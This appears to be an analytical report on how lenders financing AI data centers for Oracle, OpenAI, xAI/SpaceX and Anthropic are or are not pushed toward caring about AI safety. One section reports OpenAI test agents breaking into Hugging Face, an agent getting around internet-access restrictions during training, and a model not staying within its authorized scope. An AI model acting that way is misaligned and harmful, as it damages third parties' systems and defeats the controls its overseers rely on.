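Oracle, a database company, now also supplies computing capacity to AI developers. CoreWeave's lenders take chips and customer contracts as collateral, but many lenders financing Oracle's data centers rely on Oracle's promise to rent the finished buildings. Oracle in turn relies on OpenAI, which has reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing over five years, according to Reuters' *Oracle, CoreWeave shares drop after report flags OpenAI growth worries*. OpenAI loses money, and it accounts for half of Oracle's order backlog, according to HeadTopics' *オラクルのCDS過去最高、OpenAI依存と電力不足で財務リスク顕在化* ("Oracle's CDS at a record high"), a Japanese summary of a Business Insider article. Many lenders who have no contract with OpenAI therefore depend on its ability to pay.

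### From OpenAI's contract to the banks

Oracle sells bonds in its own name, including $18 billion in a single day in September 2025 to fund its commitments to OpenAI, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*. It also signs leases on data centers that other companies build, and those companies use the leases to get construction loans. Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI is the subtenant, so the loans stay off Oracle's balance sheet, according to *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

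| Site | Developer | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | about $10 billion of loans |
| Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | $38 billion of loans |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack Infrastructure | about $18 billion of loans |
| Michigan | Related Digital | $14 billion of bonds |

The Michigan figure comes from a Bloomberg report in Treasury & Risk. Together the sites carry about $80 billion of debt.

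The banks that arranged the construction loans planned to syndicate most of the debt, meaning sell it to other banks and institutions. JPMorgan and Japan's MUFG spent months trying to syndicate the $38 billion package, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Some banks reportedly offered discounts to buyers outside the banking industry. Banks also explored "significant risk transfers", in which a bank keeps the loan but pays a fund or insurer to bear part of any loss.

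### Who loses if OpenAI pays late

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle's shareholders would lose first. A subtenant's failure to pay does not ordinarily release the tenant, so Oracle would still owe its landlords rent. Averaged over five years, the OpenAI contract is worth $15 billion a quarter. Payments probably grow as sites open, so a missed quarter would cost Oracle less than that today. But Oracle generated only $23.1 billion of operating cash in a recent quarter and spent $28.5 billion on investment, according to *Oracle Anleihen* ("Oracle bonds"), an article on a German investor site.

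Oracle's bondholders would still receive their interest unless Oracle ran short of money, but the value of their bonds could fall at once. Oracle had $169 billion of borrowings by October 2026, according to *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026), an Economist article published by the Hindustan Times. The rating agency S&P rates Oracle BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and a downgrade could force some funds to sell because their rules exclude junk bonds. Some bondholders sued Oracle in New York in January 2026 over losses tied to its AI spending.

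Construction lenders would lose money if Oracle stopped paying rent, or if a site opened too late to repay its loan. The developer's own investment absorbs the first part of any loss. In Abilene, for example, $10 billion of the roughly $13 billion invested was debt, so the site could lose about $3 billion of value before the lenders lost anything.

Oracle also faces a risk after OpenAI's five-year contract ends. It has disclosed $248 billion of additional lease commitments, which run for at least 15 years and outlast its contracts with customers, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. If OpenAI left at the end of its contract, Oracle would owe another decade of rent and have to find other customers for the buildings.

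### What OpenAI has promised lenders

OpenAI's own bank debt looks small by comparison. Bank of America gave it a $520 million credit line in July 2026, becoming one of its largest lenders, according to Reuters' *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*. The Oracle contract will cost OpenAI that much about every three days, on average. The report mentions no covenants on the credit line.

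Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, argues that developers like OpenAI and Anthropic generally lack the credit standing of the large cloud companies. As a result, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*, companies such as Oracle and Microsoft carry the financial burden for them, along with the investors who pay for the data centers. Under this arrangement, the construction lenders negotiate with Oracle and the site's developer rather than with OpenAI, so OpenAI can get computing financed by $80 billion of debt without promising those lenders anything about how it runs its business.

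Lenders are also exposed to OpenAI through SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2026, partly to buy more of OpenAI. It also sought a $10 billion margin loan, which is a loan secured on shares, in this case its OpenAI stake. Some lenders were unsure how to value shares in a private company, and SoftBank cut its request to $6 billion, according to The Decoder's *SoftBank reportedly slashes OpenAI-backed loan from $10 billion to $6 billion*. Stanciuc's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026) reported that SoftBank reopened talks for the full $10 billion in July and offered banks a corporate guarantee.

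A lender whose only security is OpenAI shares has more reason than most to care about an accident that would ruin the company, but it would also lose if a long safety pause cut OpenAI's valuation. The guarantee weakens both concerns because SoftBank would owe the money whatever happened to the shares. When lenders worried about the collateral, they were offered a claim on SoftBank but did not get any say over OpenAI.

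### Limits on exposure to Oracle

Banks and institutional investors usually cap how much they can lose on any one borrower or tenant. Suppose a bank sets a limit of $2 billion for Oracle. If it lends $1 billion to the Texas and Wisconsin sites, $600 million to New Mexico and $400 million to Michigan, it has reached its limit and cannot lend to the Abilene site, even though different companies own the sites. Such caps slowed the sale of the Oracle loans in late 2025 and early 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times. The unsold debt stayed on the banks' books and left them less able to finance the next project.

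Vantage described its $38 billion package more favorably, telling the Journal that more than 50 lenders had taken part and that all the arranging banks had sold what they needed to.

Still, the limits changed several deals. Lenders balked at financing an expansion in Abilene with Oracle as the tenant, so Crusoe leased it to Microsoft. In Michigan, some large banks stayed out of the financing, and Related Digital chose Bank of America to lead it partly because the bank had less exposure to Oracle. Related then sold bonds instead of taking out a construction loan, and the investment manager Pimco was set to buy much of the issue. Lenders became more comfortable with Oracle after it promised to raise about $50 billion for 2026 from bonds and new stock. New stock protects lenders because it adds money that Oracle doesn't have to repay.

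By autumn 2026 the shortage had spread beyond Oracle. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* drew on interviews with more than 30 bankers, investors and executives, all of whom acknowledged that raising money had become much harder. A large European bank was close to its limit for the whole sector. Insurers often take on part of the risk of these loans, and some had told the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson months earlier that they were at or near their limits. Yields on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%. On $5 billion of debt, that adds about $100 million a year in interest.

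The price of credit default swaps (CDSs), which insure lenders against default, can also limit lending. A bank near its limit can buy them to make room for another loan, but in late November insuring Oracle's debt cost about 3.56 percentage points a year. A bank that earned 2.5 points on an Oracle-linked loan would lose money if it insured the whole amount, so it would have to charge more, hold the risk itself or decline to lend.

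These limits respond to how much a tenant has borrowed, and they work the same way whatever the tenant does with its computers.

### Cancellation rights and the New Mexico notice

Lenders also worried about contracts that let customers leave. One hedge fund told Bloomberg that it had rejected a data center deal because the customer could back out if construction ran more than three months late. Lawyers described other contracts that let customers leave after delays of 180 days or more.

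Oracle gave lenders a large example of the problem in September 2026, when it sent a force majeure notice to the developer of a New Mexico data center. The notice concerned energy delays, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, September 24, 2026). A force majeure clause excuses a company from a duty when events outside its control interfere. Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if the site missed its planned 2028 opening, but said it was not leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

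Some of the New Mexico project's $18 billion loan later sold at about 80 cents on the dollar, and some of the Texas and Wisconsin debt traded at 90 cents or less, according to *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*, a New York Times report in The Business Times. If those prices applied to the full loans, lenders would have paper losses of $3.6 billion in New Mexico and $3.8 billion in Texas and Wisconsin.

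A right to suspend payments would also make a safety pause cheaper for OpenAI, but lenders to Oracle's projects would have the same reason as CoreWeave's lenders to resist it. The contract exits that troubled investors in 2026 mostly covered late construction, which the customer does not control. Lenders would probably object even more to an exit that OpenAI could choose to trigger. By pushing for contracts with fewer exits, lenders make their loans safer but leave developers with bills that continue through a pause.

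### Slower building or different tenants?

The Abilene expansion shows how lenders can stop one company from getting a data center without preventing it from being built. Microsoft had better credit than Oracle, so it took the lease. Microsoft develops its own AI systems and also supplies computing to OpenAI, so OpenAI might still use some of the capacity. The Michigan site also went ahead, with bond investors replacing banks.

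There is some evidence of a real slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reached computing deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars in late 2025, but many did not materialize as planned, according to *AI Worries Have Returned to Wall Street. Now Come Earnings*, another Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times. The report did not blame lenders. Oracle said in April 2026 that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on schedule.

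The clearest delays since then have come from trouble getting electricity, not from lenders. Regulators in Wisconsin postponed approval of the grid that the Port Washington site needs, and the research firm Aterio thought the site was increasingly unlikely to open before 2029, a year before the debt is due. In New Mexico, Oracle has struggled to get permits for enough power, and the incoming governor has promised to pause large data center projects. These problems made lenders more cautious.

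Oracle may be starting to restrain itself. At the end of October it capped new financing through fiscal 2030, and on November 2 it reached that cap by selling $20 billion of stock and bonds, according to *Oracle Anleihen*. Pressure from lenders and shareholders probably contributed to the cap. But Oracle said on November 20 that it had fully financed its OpenAI contract, so the cap should affect growth beyond that contract more than the computing OpenAI already expects.

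In early 2026, lenders mainly moved capacity to companies with better credit. The wider shortage that autumn may affect total construction more, because companies with good credit have limits too. John Lloyd, a credit manager at the investment firm Janus Henderson, pointed out that slower financing makes existing AI infrastructure more valuable. That would help developers that already have plenty of chips, whether or not they are careful.

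### Obligations that link the borrowers

Exposure limits make more sense given how many separate loans depend on the same few companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) charted part of the industry's investment network in the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most connections.

In a November 2026 working paper summarized by Market Business News, Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su tried to measure what such links could cost. They mapped financing obligations outstanding in mid-2026, including contracts that connect payments across the industry. They then modeled a build-out in which debt paid for nearly 60% of the expansion, a share that does not describe companies' actual borrowing.

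Van Nieuwerburgh and Su simulated a future in which AI proved less productive. They then ran the simulation again with payment spillovers among key firms switched off, so that one firm's trouble no longer reduced what the others received. Private losses were roughly 30% lower in the second run, which means that about 30% of the losses in the first run came from problems passing between companies.

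The simulation doesn't estimate how likely AI is to disappoint, and the 30% depends on which contracts the researchers treated as linked. They also found that shareholders had put in enough money to absorb substantial losses on existing debt, and that future borrowing posed the greater danger.

*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, another working paper, describes a related feedback loop. It argues that long-term customer commitments support company valuations, which support more borrowing and building. If investors lose faith in the commitments, the process can run in reverse. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not started at seven big technology companies, plus more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, according to The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026).

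Van Nieuwerburgh and Su studied an economic disappointment, but a safety pause could spread losses through the same contracts if it lasted long enough to leave OpenAI unable to pay. It could hurt lenders to Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank at the same time, and those lenders would all then have a reason to want the pause to end.

### Did lenders react to OpenAI's incidents and pauses?

Credit prices may show how lenders responded to OpenAI's serious safety incident in 2026 and the several pauses that followed. Lenders should have charged more after the incident if they worried that unsafe conduct would cost them money, and more after the pauses if they worried that caution would.

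In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. By September 25, it had announced a wider pause after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

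The table sets these events beside the prices of five-year CDSs, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point a year).

| Date in 2026 | News about OpenAI | CDS prices | Reported reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 | Missed targets for users and sales | Oracle 177 | The missed targets |
| Late July | Hugging Face breach | CoreWeave 855 | Worries about AI debt |
| August | First training pause | Oracle at a multi-year high | Worries about AI debt |
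| September 24–28 | Wider pause; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Oracle at a record | Oracle's New Mexico notice |
| October 15 | — | Oracle 288, SoftBank 424, CoreWeave over 1,000 | Doubts that AI profits will cover interest costs |
| November 25 | — | Oracle 356, CoreWeave 1,314 | New Mexico's power supply; Oracle's reliance on OpenAI |

The April price comes from Treasury & Risk, and the summer prices from IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*. Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* is the source for October. The November prices come from *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* ("Shares celebrate, the credit market warns"), published on the same German site as the article on Oracle's bonds.

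These sources explain the price changes in terms of debt, revenue, power and construction. None links a change to the breach, the pauses or the shelved model. The same is true of SoftBank, whose CDS price rose from below 270 basis points at the start of the year to above 400 by October. The Business Times discussed that rise in connection with SoftBank's borrowing to invest in OpenAI.

News about OpenAI can affect lenders quickly. In April, after the Wall Street Journal reported the missed targets, the price of insuring Oracle's debt rose by as much as 7 basis points in a day, and traders attributed the rise to OpenAI's results. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough. The press might well have covered a similar reaction to the Hugging Face breach, so the lack of such coverage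 is modest evidence that lenders didn't think the breach threatened repayment.

Large financings also went ahead. On July 27, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible loan far larger than any of Oracle's. In late September, around the time of OpenAI's wider pause, SoftBank raised a record $11 billion of debt, and on October 1 it completed another $30 billion investment in OpenAI. Lenders supplied the $11 billion at nearly 10% interest, a high rate that suggests they saw plenty of risk.

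Several problems limit what this comparison can establish:

- The prices are weeks apart, so they can't isolate the effect of one day's news. Oracle's New Mexico notice and OpenAI's wider pause became public within about a day of each other.
- Traders use Oracle's CDSs to bet against AI in general. Trading grew from a little over $200 million to about $5 billion between comparable seven-week periods in 2024 and 2025, according to Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*.
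- Banks buy the same insurance to protect their construction loans. Morgan Stanley analysts thought this was probably a major reason for the surge in trading, according to Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). More lending to Oracle's projects can therefore raise the price even if lenders have learned nothing new.
- CDSs can trade only a few times a day, so one small trade can move the price a lot, as CNA's *Explainer-What are credit default swaps and why are investors watching Oracle's?* notes.

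An indirect connection is also possible. If shelving GPT-6.1 Astra lowered OpenAI's expected sales, lenders might have reacted to the lost revenue without mentioning safety. Bloomberg lists confusion over OpenAI's revenue projections among the shocks that preceded October's selloff, but does not connect it to the shelved model. If the two were connected, OpenAI's caution hurt the credit of companies that depended on it.

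The loan negotiations support the same conclusion as the prices. Reports on lending to Oracle, SoftBank and OpenAI describe lenders seeking guarantees, higher yields, more reliable tenants and fewer exits. None describes a lender asking for safety tests, reports of AI incidents or a say over releases. Such terms could exist in private. Van Nieuwerburgh points out, in an earlier paper discussed in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), that little information is public about the bank loans and private credit that pay for most data centers. But if such terms were common, one might expect some of the 30 financiers who spoke to Bloomberg to have mentioned them.

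### The dispute over a federal backstop

Lenders have less reason to monitor borrowers if they expect the government to cover their losses. That possibility became controversial in November 2025, when Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could reduce the cost of financing AI chips and allow companies to borrow more against them. She said later that day that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one developer failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

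A possible government guarantee gives lenders less reason to monitor a borrower. Suppose a loan of 100 has a 10% chance of default and lenders would lose 40 in a default, so their expected loss is 4. Close monitoring would cost 1.5 and halve the chance of default, saving lenders 2, so they would pay for it. But if they thought there was a 50% chance that the government would cover their losses, monitoring would save them only 1, and they would not pay for it. The chance of default would stay at 10%, and taxpayers would carry part of the risk.

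The larger loans that Friar mentioned would also encourage risk shifting, because shareholders would have less of their own money at stake. A government could counter this by attaching safety conditions to its guarantee. It would have more reason to do this than a private lender, because it also has to deal with harm to the public.

Lenders may still expect a government rescue despite official denials. Four US senators warned the Treasury in January 2026 that AI companies' debts could cause losses across connected financial institutions and set off a wider crisis, according to Quinn Emanuel. The more believable that warning is, the more lenders may expect the government to step in. Lenders can also hope for a rescue by private companies. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, told Bloomberg that some AI debt may ultimately depend on large technology companies stepping in, even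 where they have given no guarantee.

By late 2026, however, lenders did not seem to expect a rescue. Oracle's bonds were rated investment grade but yielded about 9%, which is more typical of risky borrowers. CoreWeave's yields were much higher.

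## xAI and SpaceX: an AI developer that sells its own bonds

Other companies owe most of the debt behind OpenAI's computing, so the price of that debt is only an indirect guide to what lenders think of OpenAI. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, offers more direct evidence because it sold its own bonds in June 2025 and investors traded them for about nine months. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, then merged it into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite internet company. SpaceX arranged to repay the old debt and began borrowing much more.

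| Date | Borrower | Debt | Interest rate | Lenders' security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | xAI | $5 billion of bonds and loans | 12.5% on most of it | xAI's assets |
| 2025–2026 | A separate chip company | up to $20 billion sought | — | Chips leased to xAI |
| By March 2026 | SpaceX | $20 billion bridge loan | 4.58% | — |
| June 2026 | SpaceX | $25 billion of bonds | 5.35% to 6.65% | None |
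| October 2026 | Another chip company | $40 billion | up to 8.75% | Probably the chips |

### Borrowing at 12.5%

xAI's first debt sale had three parts. It sold $3 billion of bonds and took out a $1 billion loan, both at a fixed 12.5%, and borrowed another $1 billion at 7.25 percentage points above the SOFR benchmark. Bautzer, writing for Reuters, put the average yield on junk bonds at about 7.6%, so xAI was paying far more than a typical risky borrower.

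xAI first offered 12% on the bonds, then raised the rate and extended the deadline by three days after a lukewarm response, Business Day (2025) reported. Investors worried about Musk's public break with President Trump and about the $1 billion a month that xAI was spending beyond its income, according to Diario Financiero's *Startup de IA de Elon Musk levanta US$ 5 mil millones* ("Elon Musk's AI startup raises $5 billion"), which relays Bloomberg reporting. The extra half point on the bonds and the fixed-rate loan cost xAI $20 million a year, less than its shortfall for one day.

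The lenders also won a covenant capping how much more secured debt xAI could raise, since new secured lenders would compete for the same collateral. xAI also revised the documents to restrict asset transfers, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange whose news page is a weaker source. Lenders to technology companies often want this protection because a borrower could otherwise move its intellectual property into a subsidiary outside their reach and borrow against it again.

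An AI developer's most valuable intellectual property may be its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make a model work. A limit on transferring weights might affect whether a developer publishes them. Publishing gives away something the lenders have a claim on, and the developer can't take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. But lenders would write such a limit to protect the model's resale value, so it might do nothing about a dangerous model if xAI kept the weights private and sold access to it.

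Published accounts of the deal mention no covenant on product safety. xAI sold the bonds privately and the full contracts are not public, so they may contain unreported terms.

### Chips in a separate company

xAI needed more money within months. It turned to Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, to arrange private loans for Nvidia chips. An SPV would buy the chips and lease them to xAI. Projections that xAI showed to potential lenders had it burning $13 billion of cash in 2025, according to 9fin, a debt news service. Valor worked with the investment firm Apollo and other lenders to raise as much as $20 billion in this way, ThePrint reported.

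Borrowing through another company may have helped xAI stay within its cap on secured debt, though none of these reports gives that as a reason. It was also supposed to keep the debt off xAI's balance sheet, but SpaceX later had to record about $13 billion of it as its own because the deal was a "failed sale-leaseback", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says SpaceX closed $40 billion debt deal for AI chips*. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back. If it keeps too much control over the asset, accountants treat the money it received as a loan.

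That accounting change did not give the lenders any new rights, but it shows that much of the financial risk had never left xAI.

### From junk to investment grade

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue that was joining Musk's most successful business.

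The merged company inherited $17.5 billion of older debt. xAI had borrowed $5 billion of it, and the other $12.5 billion came from Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, now X, which xAI had absorbed in March 2025. For more than two years, banks could not sell the Twitter loans to investors. They succeeded in early 2025, largely because X had acquired a stake in xAI that made the debt look safer, according to *SpaceX Sells $25 Billion In Bonds To Cut Elon Musk's Interest Burden*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV.

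SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to last until it could arrange longer-term financing, to pay off the old debt. In June it raised $86 billion in its IPO, then sold $25 billion of bonds, which replaced the bridge loan. Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026) described the bond sale when it was still planned at a smaller size. Investors placed orders for as much as $89 billion of the bonds.

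The $17.5 billion of old debt would have cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest, an average rate of 10.3%. Alliance News' *SpaceX bond sale weakens as traders 'scratching heads' over valuation* (2026) lists the size and interest rate of each part of the June bond issue, which give a weighted average rate of about 5.9%. At that rate, the old debt would have cost about $1 billion a year, so SpaceX saves nearly $800 million a year.

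Lenders accepted the lower rate even though the new bonds are unsecured. The limits xAI's lenders had negotiated ended when those lenders were repaid, and investment-grade bonds usually have fewer covenants than junk bonds. The merger therefore gave lenders a stronger borrower but probably less control over it.

Profit from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, couldn't cover the losses in the company's other businesses, so lenders also relied on the money shareholders had put in. Starlink had revenue of $11.4 billion in 2025 and an operating margin of 39%, according to the investor Tunguz, or about $4.4 billion in operating profit. The AI business lost $6.4 billion, and the rocket business also lost money. SpaceX held $100.8 billion in cash on June 19, after the IPO and just before the bond sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Falls Overnight*. Ross Pamphilon, an investment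 chief at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg that the case for the bonds rested on Starlink's growth and on the AI business starting to cover its own costs before the equity ran out.

### Grok's failures and the price of the bonds

xAI's bonds were on the market during two public failures of its chatbot. On July 4, 2025, days after xAI completed the debt sale, Musk announced a big improvement to Grok. Over the following days Grok praised Hitler and repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Published reports do not appear to give a price for the bonds that month, so it isn't possible to say how lenders reacted.

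In January 2026, Grok spread sexualized images and regulators began to look more closely at xAI. The one published bond price from around this time comes from BondbloX, a bond trading site, which reported the 12.5% bonds at 107.2% of face value, down 0.6 points, with a yield of 10%. Its report was about xAI's new $20 billion funding round and did not mention Grok.

Without a price from just before the images spread, one price can't show whether the bonds reacted to them. The funding round could also have moved the price up, because new money from shareholders protects lenders, or down, because xAI expected part of the round to be debt.

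In March, the bonds jumped about three points to around 117 after Bloomberg reported that xAI would repay them early, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI to repay $3 billion debt early, report claims*. They must have traded near 114 before that, about seven points higher than in January. SpaceX had bought xAI in the meantime, which is enough to explain that rise and could have hidden any effect from Grok.

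Investors who bought the bonds at the start and held them until xAI repaid them in the spring would have earned a 17% premium plus about nine months' interest, or roughly 26% in total. xAI owed most of that premium because it had agreed to compensate investors for interest lost to early repayment. The bondholders did very well from lending to a developer with two serious public failures, but their return doesn't show whether those failures worried them.

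### What the merger did to lenders' incentives

The earlier example of a cautious and a fast plan shows what changes when a developer joins a larger company. On its own, the developer owed 100 and, under the fast plan, had a 20% chance of being worth only 20.

Now suppose it merges with a company whose other businesses are worth 100. If the fast plan fails, the group is still worth 120 and can repay its lenders in full, so the lenders no longer have a reason to care which plan it chooses.

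Shareholders, however, have a reason to care, because after the merger they bear the whole loss. They expect 150 from the cautious plan and 140 from the fast one, so in this example the merger makes the company more careful by removing the incentive to shift risk onto lenders. This is the best argument that merging xAI into SpaceX made its AI safer.

It has two weaknesses. Musk controlled both companies before the merger and expected to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the IPO, so the same person still decides how much risk to take. If he is more confident in the fast plan than other shareholders are, they can't overrule him.

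The other weakness is that shareholders still count only their own losses. In the earlier release example, the developer is worth 95 if it pauses and 150 if it releases the system, except that release carries a 0.1% chance of disaster. After a merger with businesses worth 100, shareholders get 95 from the pause and an expected 149.85 from release, so they still strongly prefer release.

With a diversified parent, lenders lose nothing if the developer pauses, instead of the 5 they lost before, so they no longer have a reason to oppose a pause. But they have little reason to ask for one, because release costs them at most 0.1 on average, and nothing if the parent's other businesses survive the disaster and can still pay.

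Whether those businesses would survive depends partly on who has to compensate the victims. If a court held SpaceX responsible for xAI's product, SpaceX could use its cash and satellite business to pay much larger claims than xAI could alone, which would make xAI less judgment-proof. But owning a subsidiary does not usually make a parent company liable for the subsidiary's debts.

### The $40 billion for chips

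Investors grew warier soon after SpaceX's June bond sale. By the end of that week the bonds had lost about $305 million relative to US government bonds. An article in Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributed the loss to the fall in SpaceX's shares, the large supply of new bonds and investors' difficulty in pricing such an unusual company. By mid-July the bonds were trading at levels comparable to junk bonds, according to Fortune (2026).

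SpaceX still needed to keep borrowing. In October it sought $40 billion for Nvidia chips, reportedly $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*. An entity outside SpaceX's balance sheet would borrow the money. Apollo would lead the investors, and an Apollo-backed firm would manage the entity.

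Musk announced on October 25 that the deal had closed. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt deal, predicts neocloud shakeout*, a Reuters report, said it was unclear what he meant or whether investors had agreed on a price. Bloomberg's sources said the parties were still discussing the price that day. The next day, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that SpaceX had finalized the borrowing in recent days and that the most expensive part would cost up to 8.75%, compared with 6.65% in June. Hoffman's report supports Musk's main claim, although the full terms are not public.

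The higher borrowing cost probably did little to restrain SpaceX. If the extra two percentage points applied to the whole $40 billion, they would cost $800 million a year, while SpaceX expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on equipment and buildings in the fourth quarter alone. Musk also described most of the debt as callable, meaning SpaceX could repay it early and refinance if rates fell.

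Musk said that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and that SpaceX could still borrow because of its credit rating and its satellite and launch businesses. He had an interest in making SpaceX look stronger than its competitors, but his account fits the yields on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which exceeded 15% that autumn. Lenders had become more selective and favored a developer that could repay them even if its AI business failed.

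SpaceX's credit rating may restrain it more than the interest rate does. JPMorgan expected the company to raise $375 billion of debt from 2026 to 2030, according to Fortune, and SpaceX could hardly borrow that much with a junk rating. The US investment-grade bond market is worth roughly $8 trillion, against $3 trillion for junk bonds and similar loans combined. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that the company would borrow in a measured way to keep its rating. Limiting debt this way could slow the growth of xAI's computing, but a cash shortage would threaten the rating equally whether reckless spending or a long safety pause caused it.

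### Rent from Anthropic

Part of the money that supports SpaceX's debt now comes from Anthropic, an xAI rival that develops the Claude models. In May 2026, Anthropic secured access to SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Its contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

That comes to $15 billion a year, about ten times the annual interest on SpaceX's June bonds. SpaceX still has to pay for the chips, electricity and buildings out of the rent, so only part of it is available to lenders. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic paid the full $1.25 billion in each of the three months, it supplied about half of that revenue and a quarter of SpaceX's total revenue. The AI business made its first profit that quarter. Pamphilon had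 wanted it to become self-sufficient, and it was doing so largely by renting computers to other developers.

Google agreed to pay another $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 chips and related hardware. The deal makes SpaceX less dependent on Anthropic, and xAI could use similar deals to pay for a safety pause. If xAI stopped training and rented out 100,000 similar chips at Google's rate, SpaceX would receive about $836 million a month. Lenders might be content with such a pause, or even welcome it.

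A tenant would probably want the chips for longer than a short pause lasts, and setting up the service would take time. Renting them out would also give a rival the capacity that xAI had stopped using, so the pause would slow xAI's own work without necessarily reducing risky AI development in the industry.

SpaceX's lenders now have a financial interest in Anthropic's safety as well as xAI's. If an accident ruined Anthropic, SpaceX could lose its largest known computing customer, although other developers might take over the chips. For SpaceX's lenders, as for CoreWeave's, a pause that Anthropic could afford would matter much less than a government order that stopped every developer from training. Such an order would halt xAI's own work while demand from its tenants fell.

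## Anthropic: a bank credit line, leased chips and suppliers' guarantees

Anthropic, whose rent helps SpaceX repay its lenders, has little ordinary debt of its own. At the end of September 2026 it owed $6.2 billion, all to Amazon, and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) ("Anthropic's revenue reaches $33.2 billion to September"). It had also signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. These contracts can discourage a safety pause as much as a loan would, because Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it.

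The figures come from the registration statement, or S-1, that Anthropic filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, and from an amendment filed a week later. Anthropic's obligations fall into three layers.

| Layer | Size | Who can demand payment | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | $15 billion, unused at the end of September | Banks led by Morgan Stanley | Guarantees and security, until Anthropic's credit ratings are high enough |
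| Leased chips | $35 billion, then $63 billion | The companies that own the chips, and their lenders | Anthropic's rent, the chips and Broadcom's support |
| Purchases and leases | $895.4 billion | Cloud companies, chip owners and landlords | Contracts that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel |

The layers overlap, since the $895.4 billion presumably includes Anthropic's rent on the leased chips.

### The bank credit line

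The $15 billion line is a revolving credit facility, which lets Anthropic borrow, repay and borrow again for five years. The banks agreed to it in September 2026, expanding an earlier package of about $3 billion. They hold guarantees and security, but will release both if at least two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

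Banks usually lend to investment-grade companies without collateral, because such companies seldom default and can borrow elsewhere if a bank insists on collateral. Releasing the collateral would also let Anthropic pledge the same assets to another lender. The banks would still charge more for a weaker rating. Their margin is 0.75 percentage points if Anthropic has an A rating and 1.25 points at BBB-. If Anthropic had borrowed the whole $15 billion, a downgrade from A to BBB- would cost it $75 million a year, which is less than half a day of its third-quarter revenue.

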